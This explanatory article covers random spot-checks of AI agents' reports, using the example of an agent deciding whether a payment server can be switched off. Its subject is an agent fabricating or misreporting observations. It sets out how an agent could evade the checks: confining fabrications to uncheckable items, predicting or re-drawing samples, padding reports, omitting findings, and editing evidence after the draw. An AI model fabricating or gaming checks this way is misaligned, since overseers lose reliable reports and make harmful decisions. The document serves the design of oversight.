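# Random spot-checks of an AI agent's reported observations, and the agent that fabricates only what cannot be checked

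## What a judge checks when an AI agent reports what it saw

A random spot-check is a way to keep an AI agent honest about what it observed. An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. It runs commands, opens files, queries databases, reads web pages and sometimes exchanges messages with people. Whoever set the task rarely watches these steps and makes decisions based on the agent's report. In a spot-check, they verify a few randomly chosen observations from the report before deciding, and penalise the agent if any are false.

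Software development shows how much can depend on an agent's report, because coding agents already do long stretches of work alone. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between developers and coding agents in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They call the report the "primary account" of what the agent changed and established. Developers use it to decide whether to accept the work, and a later agent that takes over the job reads it instead of retracing the steps. In one case, an agent changed how a program set up its database and told the user that the missing tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the set-up routine discarded every command it should have run. Restarting the server was an easy way to test that claim, but much of what agents report can't be tested so easily.

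### The payment server

Suppose a company wants to switch off an old payment server so that it isn't paying to run a machine it may no longer need. If a shop or forgotten nightly job still depends on the server, switching it off will make payments fail. The company asks an agent to find out whether anything does. The agent investigates for a week, recommends switching the server off, and supports this with N = 200 observations.

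An *observation*, or item, is one thing the agent says it saw. Item 14 might be that the checkout service's configuration file names only the new server. Item 131 might be that no traffic reached the old server between two and three on Tuesday morning, and item 177 that a woman in accounts said on the phone that refunds had moved to the new system in spring. The *report* is the full list of items plus the recommendation. The *judge* is the human manager or other AI system that must make a decision based on the report.

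The judge could verify 120 of the 200 items. These *checkable* items concern stored logs, configuration files and database rows, all of which still exist. The other 80 are *uncheckable* with the resources the judge has. They concern live traffic that nobody else recorded, web pages that have since changed, and conversations with staff. With a month and a team of investigators, the company might reconstruct some of the 80, but that much work would defeat most of the purpose of using the agent.

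A *re-check* is the judge's own verification of one item. Even a checkable item takes some work to verify (getting access, finding the right file, confirming that it is the version from the right day), and the judge has time for n = 20 re-checks. The judge hopes to catch any *fabricated item*, which is an observation that the agent did not make or that it altered before reporting. The report contains k fabricated items, but the judge does not know k, which may well be zero.

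### Why a second AI does not settle it

An alternative is to give the agent an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do, and one wins at the other's expense. Its central assumption is that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, each debater does best by telling the truth and exposing the other's errors.

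Debate could work well against bad reasoning. If the agent argues that three quiet weeks prove nobody uses the payment server, an opponent can point out that some accounts settle once a quarter. But the opponent cannot check item 177, because it was not on the phone call. It can claim the call never happened, the agent can insist that it did, and the judge has only their conflicting claims to go on. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that when debaters reveal parts of something the judge cannot see, debate works only if they cannot lie about those parts.

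"AI safety via debate" describes an experiment in which two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge program that saw nothing else. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not invent one. With six pixels revealed, the judge identified the digit correctly 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random. In a looser version for human players, a debater could lie about the colour of a spot, but the opponent saw the same picture and could reveal that pixel to the judge.

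Later work has mostly kept some such guarantee. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which the judge can verify one feature of the world per debate. It leaves out lying because an opponent can point out a lie, which the judge can then test and penalise. This requires an opponent who knows the truth and a judge who can check the claim. When observations are private, the opponent doesn't know the truth in any of the 200 cases unless it repeats the investigation, and in 80 of them the judge can't check the claim either.

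In experiments with written evidence, quotations can be checked against the text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters had read a story that the judge had not, and a small program marked each quotation that exactly matched the story as verified. The judge instructions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) warn against trusting any quotation without that mark. A phone call leaves no text to check against, so the judge in the payment case has to check some of the facts itself. Debate can at best help it decide what the verified facts mean.

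### One round of spot-checking

A round begins when the agent submits its numbered list and its recommendation. The judge first stores the report so that the agent can no longer change it. Without this *commitment*, an agent that learned which items would be checked could correct those and leave the rest unchanged.

The judge then picks 20 of the 120 checkable items at random, so each has a one-in-six chance of being picked. Drawing from all 200 items would waste effort, because on average eight of the 20 picks would be items the judge cannot verify. The agent may know the odds, but while it is writing the report it must not know which 20 items the judge will check.

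The judge now re-checks each item in the sample. If item 14 is in the sample, the judge opens the version of the checkout service's configuration file that was in force on the day the agent claims to have read it, and looks for server names. This is a much narrower job than deciding whether the company still needs the payment server, which probably helps. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people hard questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, along with an AI system's answers, and let them research the questions online. The participants became more confident in the system's answers, including the wrong ones. Checking whether a particular line in a file reads as the agent reported leaves less room than open-ended research for finding what one expects to find.

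The judge rules on each item separately. If all twenty are true, the report passes the spot-check and the judge weighs the recommendation on its merits. If the configuration file lists the old server as a fallback, item 14 is false and the agent receives a penalty R, which might be a low reward in training or the rejection of the entire report. The penalty has to outweigh the agent's gain G from a successful fabrication, after allowing for the chance that the draw misses it. An agent whose items are all true won't be penalized whichever items are drawn, as long as the judge's re-checks are accurate.

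The judge can also infer something from twenty passes about the 100 checkable items it never opened, because any of those could have been selected instead. It can infer nothing comparable about the 80 items that can't be checked. Under *AS 2315*, the audit-sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, every item in the population should have an opportunity to be selected. The 80 uncheckable items have no such opportunity, and an agent that knows which ones they are can limit its inventions to them, which is *selective fabrication*.

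### The log and the world

A judge can re-check a reported item against the agent's log or against the world itself. The log is the sequence of tool calls the agent executed and the output that came back. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) separates the log from the agent's plan and its report, which are both texts that the agent wrote. The log can settle whether the agent saw what it claims to have seen, but the judge has to check the world to find out whether the claim is true.

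Researchers use both standards. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files, then searched the transcripts for lines from each file. If an agent claims to have read a file whose contents never reached it, the claim is false however good the review is, and a judge can establish this without guessing at the agent's intentions. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) instead compares the agent's claim to have finished a task with the actual state of the database, in one of its test suites, which simulates personal apps.

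A judge can check an agent's report against its log or against the world, and either check can mislead. If the agent queried a backup of the payments database that stopped updating in June and reported no transactions since, the report would match the log even though the server might still be taking payments every day. If the agent read a configuration file correctly on Monday and an engineer edited it on Wednesday, a judge who looked at the file on Friday would find the report false, though the log would show that the agent accurately reported what it read. The judge should therefore compare the report with the world as it was when the agent says it looked, and should note the time of each observation as well as its content.

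A log may also contain a genuine result that is irrelevant to the claim. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was real, but it was for the previous version of the software, and the new one had not started. A judge who searched the log for the word "healthy" would have passed the item.

Logs are still useful if someone other than the agent keeps them. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a wrapper that sits between the agent and its tools, copies every call into a directory where the agent cannot write, and lets a script compare the copies with the agent's own account. This shows which tools ran and with what inputs and outputs, but not whether the agent described the output fairly. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports three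 emails from Alice about the deadline. The user is trusting that the agent queried the mailbox, that three messages came back, and that they are about the deadline. An independent log can confirm the first two points directly, but someone has to read the emails to confirm the third. The company in the payment example kept no independent log of live traffic, which is why those readings are among the 80.

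A judge gains little by consulting the same source as the agent. If the agent queried a stale backup and got an empty result, a second query to that backup would return the same result and the item would pass. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty in verification, because the checker often has only the worker's information. It asks that any claim of verification include what the checker examined and where.

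### Fabrication, error and omission

A failed re-check shows that an item is false, but not why. The agent may have made it up, misread a server name, or trusted a stale backup. American rules on research misconduct make a distinction that is useful here. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Fabrication* (2024) entry defines the term as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Changing real data counts as *Falsification* (2024), and the definition of *Research misconduct* (2024) excludes honest error. Here, "fabricated item" covers both invented and altered observations, but not honest mistakes.

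With AI agents, it can be hard to tell fabrication from error. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke agents' tools and counted as "confident fabrication" any wrong answer that an agent then asserted as fact. This happened most when tools returned partial data. But by the definition used here, an agent that receives half a table and correctly reports the total of that half has made an error, while an agent that reports a total after its query returned nothing has fabricated it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents mostly admit a failure when the tool's reply states it, and invent values when they have to infer the failure. This suggests that much fabrication comes from a habit of filling gaps rather than a plan to deceive, though it harms the judge's decision about the server just as much either way.

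The cause of a false item affects what the judge should do next. A miscounted row calls for a correction, but an invented row casts doubt on everything else the agent reported, including the 80 items that nobody can verify. Auditors are expected to make the same distinction under the PCAOB standard, under which discovering fraud ordinarily calls for a broader rethink than discovering an error. A judge that applies a fixed penalty to every false item doesn't have to determine motive, but it will sometimes punish an honest agent. A judge also shouldn't count an item as false merely because the evidence is thin. Yang and colleagues separate claims that conflict with the records from claims that go beyond what the records establish, and the latter may still turn out to be true.

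An omission leaves nothing in the report to check. If the agent noticed a nightly refund job that connects to the old server but left it out, the judge could re-check all 200 reported items, find every one true, and still not learn about the job. The PCAOB standard for company audits notes that sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones, and tells auditors to sample from a source that would include them, such as shipping documents when the worry is unrecorded sales. Similarly, the judge could sample from the old server's own list of connected programs and see whether the agent accounted for each. Smyth and colleagues could identify agents that didn't disclose unread files only because the researchers had the complete list of files.

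Spot-checks can even make omission worse. If a judge penalizes only false items, the safest report is a short one. Yang and colleagues warn of this when they discuss how to score agents' reports. In one of their cases, an agent claimed to have added an explanatory tooltip in seven places but had not added it to one of them, a chart button. A faithful correction keeps the other six places and flags the button. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the falsehood, but the reader would no longer learn about the work the agent did.

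## Fixing the report before the sample is drawn

In the payment-server case, the judge stores the agent's report before picking the 20 items to re-check. Otherwise the agent could correct those 20 and leave its other fabrications in place. But storing the report first is not enough if the agent can predict which items the judge will pick or get the judge to pick again.

An agent that can predict the draw can cheat without changing its report after the draw. If the judge always checks the first 20 items, the agent can put its fabrications further down. Even a partial prediction helps. Rescorla (2009), in *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness*, treats an audit as a game in which an attacker picks units to tamper with, an auditor picks units to inspect, and the attacker wins if the two sets don't overlap. Auditors often use a program that stretches a short starting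 number, the *seed*, into a long random-looking sequence, and Rescorla warns that small seeds give the attacker an advantage. A two-digit seed allows only 100 possible samples, so an agent could compute them all in advance and fabricate the items that appear in the fewest. A judge that is a language model should use a proper random-number generator instead of naming 20 numbers itself, since an agent built on the same model might guess which numbers it would name.

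The agent can also get the judge to repeat a random draw. It submits a report, sees the sample, claims that the upload failed, and submits again. Each submission gets a new sample, and the agent needs only one that misses its fabrications.

### From a list of hashes to a sample

A judge can block all of this by making the agent commit to its report before the sample exists. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) describe NoCherry, a protocol that does this even when the judge never receives the full report. They designed it mainly for private AI benchmarks, whose owners want to show that their test questions are sound but can't publish them all because AI developers might then train on them.

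An agent's report can pose the same problem. Suppose a contractor runs the agent that investigates the payment server, and the agent's observations contain customer details that the contractor can't hand over in full. An outside auditor agrees to look at 20 of the 120 checkable items.

The contractor begins by *hashing* each item. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that produce the same string. If the contractor later changes a single character of item 14, the hash will no longer match. But a plain hash can reveal a short item. If item 131 is a count of transactions, an outsider could hash every number from zero to a million and see which hash matches. The contractor therefore joins each item's hash to a secret random string, called a *salt*, and hashes the two together. NoCherry's salts are 32 bytes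 long, which is too long to guess.

The contractor lists the 120 salted hashes, adds a statement of what share of the items it will open, and signs the list. This signed list is the commitment. It goes to several independently operated servers, and each records when it arrived. The servers don't see the items.

The sample is then drawn using a random number that will not exist for another few seconds. It comes from a *randomness beacon*, a service that publishes a new random number on a fixed schedule. NoCherry uses the beacon network drand, whose operators jointly produce a number every three seconds, and no operator can produce or predict it alone. Before signing the commitment, the contractor records the current beacon round, a, in it, and the random number from round a + 2 determines the sample. A server must reject any list that arrives less than a second before that round is due.

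The signed round number keeps servers from drawing different samples from the same list. Without it, two servers that received the list on either side of a beacon tick would use different random numbers, and the contractor could show whichever sample looked better. When Karamuk and colleagues spread the arrivals at three test servers over 1.5 seconds, the servers did not all use the same round in 30 of 60 trials. With the signed number, all 807 submissions that the servers accepted used the right round.

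Once the beacon's number is published, anyone with the commitment can derive the sample. NoCherry combines the number with the hash of the whole commitment, uses the result to shuffle the list, and takes the agreed share of entries. In a second mode, NoCherry randomly selects or skips each item separately. This suits a party that registers items one at a time, but the sample size varies.

Finally, the contractor *opens* the 20 selected items by handing over each one with its salt. The auditor recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list, confirms the beacon's number and the registration time, and reruns the selection. A selected item that the contractor can't open counts as a failure. The auditor now knows these are the right 20 items in their original form, and can start checking whether they are accurate, for example whether the configuration file matches item 14.

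### What the protocol takes on trust

Karamuk and colleagues list five assumptions. Three concern standard cryptography: nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, nobody can forge a signature, and the keyed hash that selects the items behaves like a random choice. A fourth is that too few of the beacon's operators collude to be able to predict its output.

The fifth assumption, that at least one of the servers the auditor relies on reports the registration time honestly, is the most open to doubt. A dishonest server could wait for the beacon's number, let the contractor build a list whose sample looks good, and sign a receipt with an earlier time, and the receipt would show no sign of this. The auditor can guard against this by naming several servers in advance and demanding a receipt from each, so that a cheating contractor would have to corrupt all of them. Karamuk and colleagues concede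 that this assumption is "close to the property one would like to prove".

Assuming that one of several servers is honest still requires much less trust than relying completely on a single timekeeper. But the protocol is new. Its security arguments are sketches, the tests ran on a local set-up, and the current version has not been used in production.

### Drawing again until the sample is clean

Registering on time doesn't stop the contractor from registering many lists. Reordering the items, changing the salts or adding a dummy entry changes the commitment's hash, and therefore the sample. The contractor can register all these versions within a few seconds, with the same round number, and later show the auditor only the one whose sample missed the fabrications.

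Karamuk and colleagues work this out for 1,000 items, of which ten are bad, and a sample of 100. A single sample contains at least one bad item with probability P = 0.65, so the cheater escapes with probability 0.35. With g independent samples to choose from, the cheater fails only if every one of them contains a bad item. The probability of that is P multiplied by itself g times, so

probability of escape = 1 − P^g.

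With two attempts, the cheater escapes with probability 0.57. With five, the probability rises to 0.88, because the chance that all five fail is 0.65 to the fifth power, or about 0.12. The auditor still opens 100 items chosen by a fair beacon and finds them all sound, but that is now very weak evidence that the report is honest.

More fabrications make repetition less effective. With fifty bad items, five attempts raise the chance of escape only from 0.0045 to 0.022. But a computer program can easily make more than five attempts. Committing to 100,000 items took a fifth of a second on a laptop, and signing took less than a tenth more. By the same formula, a cheater with fifty bad items that could make a thousand hidden attempts would escape about 99% of the time. Hidden repetition also greatly increases the penalty needed to deter cheating.

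NoCherry allows one commitment per name. The name consists of the contractor's signing key, a label for the series of audits, and a sequence number, and the auditor fixes it in advance. An honest server registers the first list it receives under a name and refuses any different one. The auditor demands receipts for the same list from every required server, so a single honest server is enough to limit the contractor to one draw under that name, even if all the others help it cheat.

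The contractor might still try to abandon a draw. It sees the beacon's number as soon as everyone else does, so it knows its sample before the auditor has received any receipts. If the sample looks bad, it can say a server was down and ask to start again under a new name. The excuse would be believable, because in one set-up that Karamuk and colleagues tested, only 39 of 70 trials went through at all three servers.

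People who generate random numbers jointly have long faced this problem. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) describes schemes in which each participant commits to a secret number and then reveals it, and the combined numbers give the result. The last participant to reveal can see the result in advance and back out if they don't like it, which the paper calls the "hit the reset button" attack. One remedy is to require each participant to post a bond, which they lose if they refuse to reveal their number.

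In NoCherry, the auditor instead asks the servers which list they hold under the agreed name. If they hold one, the audit uses that list, and the contractor fails unless it completes the list. The auditor accepts a new name only if every server answers and none has a record of the old one. This is hard on an honest contractor with a bad connection, because a real fault at one server now leads to a failed audit instead of another try.

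None of this helps if the contractor can switch to a different signing key, and new keys are easy to create, so someone has to tie each key to an accountable party. Karamuk and colleagues plan to deploy their system as a benchmark shared by several institutions, where each institution gets one place by invitation. AI agents could make this harder, because an operator can run a hundred copies of an agent on the same task and submit only a report whose sample passed the check. The auditor would have to treat all hundred copies as one party with one draw.

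### Outsourced computing and elections

Commit-then-sample is older than AI agents. In the early 2000s, projects such as SETI@home sent scientific calculations to millions of strangers' computers, and a participant could save effort by inventing some of the results. In *Uncheatable Grid Computing and Its Application in Drug Discovery*, Murugesan and Du apply a commit-then-sample scheme that Du and colleagues proposed in 2004. In their example, a supervisor pays someone to try 100 million ways of fitting two molecules together and report the best 100. The supervisor can't tell from that list whether the participant tried the rest.

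Under the scheme, the participant hashes its results in pairs, hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. This structure is a *Merkle tree*, and the final hash commits the participant to every result below it. The supervisor then asks for a random selection of the results. The participant sends each one with the few neighbouring hashes that the supervisor needs to recompute the final hash.

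For one program with ten billion scores and a sample of 1,000, this cut the data sent from 20 gigabytes to about half a megabyte. The supervisor had to recompute only one score in ten million. But it could have recomputed any of them, unlike the payment-server judge, which can't check 80 of its items at all.

Election officials follow the same order with less cryptography. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), most counties must upload two hashed files by the tenth day after the election: a list of where every ballot is stored, and the voting system's record of how it read each ballot. On the thirteenth day, members of the public roll a ten-sided die at a public meeting to produce a seed of at least 20 digits. A published program turns the seed into a list of ballots, and bipartisan boards compare those paper ballots with the uploaded records.

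A 20-digit seed has too many possible values for anyone to prepare for them all, which addresses Rescorla's worry. The public can also watch the dice being rolled. Pennsylvania used the same method in November 2026, when ten state employees took turns rolling dice on a livestream, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026).

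### True, complete and unchanged

A commitment shows only that the report has not changed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes anchoring hashes of AI agents' records on a blockchain, claims only that a hash can prove that a record existed in a particular form by a certain time and that nobody has since altered it undetected. If the agent invented its phone call with the woman in accounts before it committed, the hash preserves the invention. The proposal also names faked tool-call records as a problem, and a fake hashed promptly looks as good as a genuine record.

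A commitment also does not show that the list is complete. If the agent left out the nightly refund job, no sample from its list will include it. Colorado's rule partly addresses this problem by requiring each county to keep a list of its ballots independently of the voting system. The number of electronic vote records must equal the number of ballot cards on that list. A judge with an independent log of the agent's tool calls could likewise check that the report accounts for every query. This would reveal a query the agent left out, but not a job that appeared in a query's output and that the agent chose not to mention.

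An agent could change the evidence as well as the report. If it can edit the checkout service's configuration file, it could wait for the draw and then make the file match an invented item 14. Colorado counties keep their ballots in sealed containers, and the audit board has to compare the seals with the custody log before it examines a ballot. For the payment server, the judge could copy the logs and configuration files before drawing the sample and keep the copy where the agent can't change it.

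### When the judge already has the whole report

Most of NoCherry's components are unnecessary if the judge receives all 200 items at once and nobody else has to trust the draw. The judge can replace the hashes by saving a copy of the report out of the agent's reach. The items don't need salts, because nothing has to be hidden from the judge. The judge also knows when the report arrived without asking a server. An ordinary secure random-number generator can replace the beacon, as long as the agent can't see its output or guess its seed.

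The judge still has to limit the agent to one draw. The simplest rule is to count the first complete submission. If the agent sends a corrected version after learning which items the judge picked, the judge can read the corrections but should keep the original result on record. Otherwise the agent can keep resubmitting until it passes. Keeping the sample secret until the re-checks are over also helps, especially if the agent still has access to the systems it reported on.

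If the company later has to convince its bank that it investigated the old server properly, the bank can't tell whether the judge drew 20 items at random or picked 20 that were sure to pass. Karamuk and colleagues point out the same weakness in TRUCE, an earlier system for private benchmarks, where the auditor chooses the items with its own random numbers and third parties can't re-check the choice. The judge could satisfy the bank by registering a hash of the report with independent servers and drawing the sample from a later beacon value, under the same limit of one draw per name. But the agent can then work out the sample as soon as the judge can, so the judge needs to secure the evidence before the beacon value comes out.

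## The chance that a sample contains a fabricated item

If the agent can neither predict the draw nor repeat it, the judge's chance of catching a fabrication depends on how many items the report holds (N), how many the judge re-checks (n), and how many the agent fabricated (k). In the simplest case, which we assume for now, the judge can verify any of the 200 items about the payment server and never gets a re-check wrong. The judge then draws its 20 checks from all 200 items, so each item has a one-in-ten chance of being picked.

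If re-checks are perfect, the judge needs to re-check only one fabricated item to show that the agent fabricated. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues make the same point about regulators in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*. If a regulator compares a platform's answers with an independent source that should match them exactly, a single mismatch is enough to show manipulation. The detection probability P is therefore the chance that the judge's sample contains at least one of the k fabricated items.

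### Counting the samples

It is easier to count the samples that contain no fabrication. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a when the order doesn't matter. The judge could draw C(N, n) different samples, all equally likely. A sample misses every fabrication if all n of its items come from the N − k true ones, and there are C(N − k, n) samples like that. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of a miss, so

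P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n).

These numbers are enormous, but most of the factors cancel. Imagine that the judge has already picked its 20 items in secret, and that the agent's fabrications now fall on the list one at a time. The first falls on an unchecked item with probability 180/200. If it does, 179 of the remaining 199 items are unchecked, so the second also escapes with probability 179/199, and so on. For five fabrications,

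chance of a miss = 180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 × 176/196 ≈ 0.59,

and P is about 0.41. For a single fabrication P is 0.10, and for ten it is about 0.66.

For a fixed total number of items, swapping the sample size and the number of fabricated items doesn't change the chance that the sample contains a fabrication. Twenty checks are as likely to include at least one of five fabricated items as five checks are to include at least one of twenty. Aslam, Popa and Rivest use this symmetry in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, a paper on election audits.

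All five factors in the example are close to 0.9, the share of items that the judge leaves unchecked. Treating them as equal gives a handy approximation:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k.

The approximation gives 0.410 for k = 5 and 0.651 for k = 10, while the exact values are 0.413 and 0.660. It never overstates the chance that the sample contains a fabricated item, because each fabrication left out of the sample takes up one of the unchecked places and leaves fewer for the others.

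The gap widens when fabrications make up much of the report. Karamuk and colleagues give an example with 100 items, 50 of them bad, and a single check. The chance of hitting a bad item is 0.5, but the approximation gives 0.395. The lower figure is correct for NoCherry's other mode, which selects or skips each item separately. With a 1% chance per item, that mode selects one item on average, but about 37% of the time it selects none. For a judge that draws a fixed number of items, the approximation is more accurate when the smaller of n and k is the exponent. Swapping them in this example gives exactly 0.5.

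Karamuk and colleagues calculated the exact probabilities for several dataset sizes. The table adds a row for the payment-server report, calculated the same way.

| Items (N) | Checks (n) | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.050 | 0.230 | 0.416 | 0.972 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.416 | 0.670 | 0.999 |
| 200 (payment server) | 20 | 0.100 | 0.413 | 0.660 | 0.998 |
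| 1,000 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.410 | 0.653 | 0.996 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.410 | 0.651 | 0.995 |

A random 10% sample will almost always contain at least one fabricated item if the agent made up fifty, but there is only a 10% chance of this if it made up only one.

### How many checks the judge needs

The judge may prefer to start from the risk it can accept. Let β be the chance of a miss that it will tolerate. Setting (1 − n/N)^k equal to β and solving for n gives

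n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/k)).

To catch the agent 95% of the time, the judge sets β = 0.05. With 200 items, the judge then needs about 50 checks if the agent fabricated ten of them, 90 if it fabricated five, 155 if two, and 190 if one.

*On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) proposes nearly the same formula, at 95% confidence, as an estimate for election audits. Aslam and colleagues later proved that the formula never gives too small a sample. They also tightened it by replacing N with N − (k − 1)/2, and the result is still simple enough for an election official to work out on a pocket calculator. For five fabrications, the tighter version gives 89.2, which rounds up to the exact answer, 90.

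The judge doesn't know k, so to use any of these formulas it has to pick the smallest number of fabrications that would matter to its decision and plan for that number. If the agent fabricated more, the judge is more likely to catch it.

### Longer reports

Suppose the next investigation produces 2,000 observations instead of 200. Whether the judge needs ten times as many checks depends on how the number of fabrications grows with the number of observations.

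An agent that wants a particular decision might need the same five false items however long the report is. In the approximation with k as the exponent, n and N appear only as the fraction n/N, so the judge has to check the same fraction of the report to keep the same chance of detection. A 10% sample catches at least one of five fabrications about 41% of the time at either length, but it takes 20 checks for the short report and 200 for the long one. If the judge makes only 20 checks on the long report, the chance drops to about 5%. An agent could deliberately lower the chance of detection by padding its report with true but trivial observations.

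An agent that makes things up out of habit is different. Suppose it invents a value whenever a tool returns nothing, and this affects 5% of its items. A report ten times as long then contains ten times as many fabrications. Writing f for the fabricated share, k/N, the swapped approximation becomes

P ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^n,

and the length of the report has dropped out. Twenty checks catch this agent about 64% of the time whether it reports 2,000 items or 20,000. Aslam and colleagues compare this to well-mixed sand with a few black grains in it. A handful is as likely to contain a black grain if it comes from a beach as if it comes from a bucket.

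Random checks can help customers catch a storage company that no longer has all their data. The company might lose some files and keep quiet about it, or delete files that nobody opens and sell the space again. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) proposes a way to detect this. The customer asks the company to prove that it still has a random selection of a file's blocks. The company must compute a short proof from those blocks, which the customer can verify without downloading the file.

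*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, a longer version of the work, considers a file of 10,000 blocks of which the company has corrupted 1%. Checking 460 random blocks detects the corruption more than 99% of the time. About 460 checks are also enough for a file of a million blocks with 1% corrupted, because the chance that all 460 miss the corrupted blocks is roughly 0.99^460, or just under 0.01. But if only one block is corrupted, 460 checks find it 4.6% of the time in the smaller file and 0.05% of the time in the larger one.

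Rules that fix a percentage in advance are therefore hard to justify. Aslam and colleagues criticise flat 1% audits, such as California required for its elections. By their rule of thumb, a judge that wants a 95% chance of finding at least one bad item should take a sample large enough to contain three on average. A 1% sample does that only if there are at least 300 bad items in total, and the county in their worked example has only 400 precincts.

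### One decisive false observation

An agent trying to deceive has good reason to keep k small. Aslam and colleagues assume an attacker who corrupts only as many precincts as he needs to get the result he wants. They also point out that ruling out fraud entirely requires checking everything.

In an election, the winning margin sets a minimum on how much an attacker must corrupt. Suppose there are 400 equal-sized precincts and the winner leads by 1%. Aslam and colleagues assume that an attacker would switch at most 20% of the votes in any precinct, because a bigger swing would look suspicious. Switching 20% of the votes changes the gap between the two candidates by 40% of that precinct's votes, so an attacker must corrupt at least 2.5% of the precincts, or ten, to produce a false 1% lead. Auditors can therefore plan for k = 10, and checking 103 precincts gives them a 95% chance of catching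 the fraud.

A similar minimum applies when nuclear inspectors check items that a plant's operator has declared. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, explain that the International Atomic Energy Agency bases its sample sizes on the chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to add up to a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. If each item holds only a little material, the operator has to tamper with many items to reach that quantity. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models an operator who empties as few items as possible, but it lets the amount of material vary from item to item, so the number the operator must falsify is uncertain.

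The payment server example has no comparable minimum. Suppose the checkout service's configuration file lists the old server as a fallback, but the agent reports in item 14 that the file lists only the new one. The other 199 items are true. The company switches off the old server, and the first time the new one goes down, customers can't pay. Twenty random checks have a 10% chance of including item 14. The judge would need 190 checks to raise that to 95%, which would mean repeating nearly the whole investigation.

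More checks also raise the chance of detection slowly when only one item is fabricated. Going from 20 checks to 40 raises the chance of catching at least one of ten fabrications from 0.66 to 0.90, but it raises the chance of catching a single fabrication only from 0.10 to 0.20. If the judge can tell in advance that the decision depends on item 14, it would do better to check that item deliberately than to rely on random selection.

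### Making one lie need several

People who store data have the same problem, since changing a single bit can make an encrypted file useless. Ateniese and colleagues solve it with an error-correcting code, which makes small amounts of damage harmless. Before handing the file over, the customer divides it into groups of blocks and uses the code to add extra blocks to each group. In one set-up, each group of 100 blocks gets eight extra ones, and the customer can rebuild any eight missing blocks in the group from the other 100. Data is beyond recovery only if the storage company loses at least nine blocks from the same group.

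This alone is not enough, because a malicious company that knew the groups could delete exactly nine blocks from one of them. In a file of 108,000 blocks, 460 random checks would detect this only about 4% of the time. The customer therefore assigns blocks to groups in a secret order, then shuffles and encrypts the extra blocks, so that the company can't tell which blocks belong together. The company would then have to delete a great many blocks before it was likely to remove nine from one group, and a modest sample would almost certainly include a deleted block. Ateniese and colleagues report that for reasonable settings the code improves the guarantee from about one in a hundred to one in ten billion.

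The customer can do this because it has the true file first and computes the extra blocks from it. The judge in the payment case never has the true observations. It first receives an account of the configuration file in the agent's report, where item 14 is already false. Adding an error-correcting code to the report would only protect the false version from damage. The code also relies on an exact mathematical relation between the blocks in a group, and the contents of different company files usually have no such relation.

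Sometimes, though, observations constrain one another. If the checkout service falls back to the old server, there might be a firewall rule that lets it connect, regular test connections in the old server's log, and a few payments in the old server's database from the last time the new one failed. If the report has to cover all of these, falsifying item 14 alone would contradict the other three, and the judge could notice that just by reading the report. To keep the report consistent, the agent has to falsify all four items, which raises the chance that 20 random checks include a falsified item from 0.10 to 0.35.

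Such links are looser than those in a code. The new server may never have failed, and then the old database would contain no recent payments whether or not the fallback exists. An agent that chooses what to report can also leave out the firewall rule. These links are more useful if the judge specifies, before the investigation starts, which related records the report must cover.

### What twenty clean re-checks support

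Now suppose that the judge re-checks 20 items and finds them all true. If a share f of a very long report were false, 20 checks would all come up clean with probability (1 − f)^20. That probability falls to 5% when

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

So the judge can be 95% confident that less than about 14% of the items it sampled from are false. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* gives the same formula for bounding the rate of bad reactions when no patient in a small trial has one.

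Because the payment-server report has only 200 items, the exact formula gives a slightly better limit. If 27 items were fabricated, a sample of 20 would include none of them 4.7% of the time, and if 26 were, 5.3% of the time. A sample with no fabricated items therefore lets the judge rule out 27 or more at 95% confidence, but not 26.

If more than about 30 checks all come back clean, you can estimate the upper limit on the false share more easily by dividing three by the number of checks. The limit is about 5% after 60 clean checks and about 1% after 300. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule for drug trials, and cautions that a trial in which nobody was harmed doesn't show that the drug is harmless.

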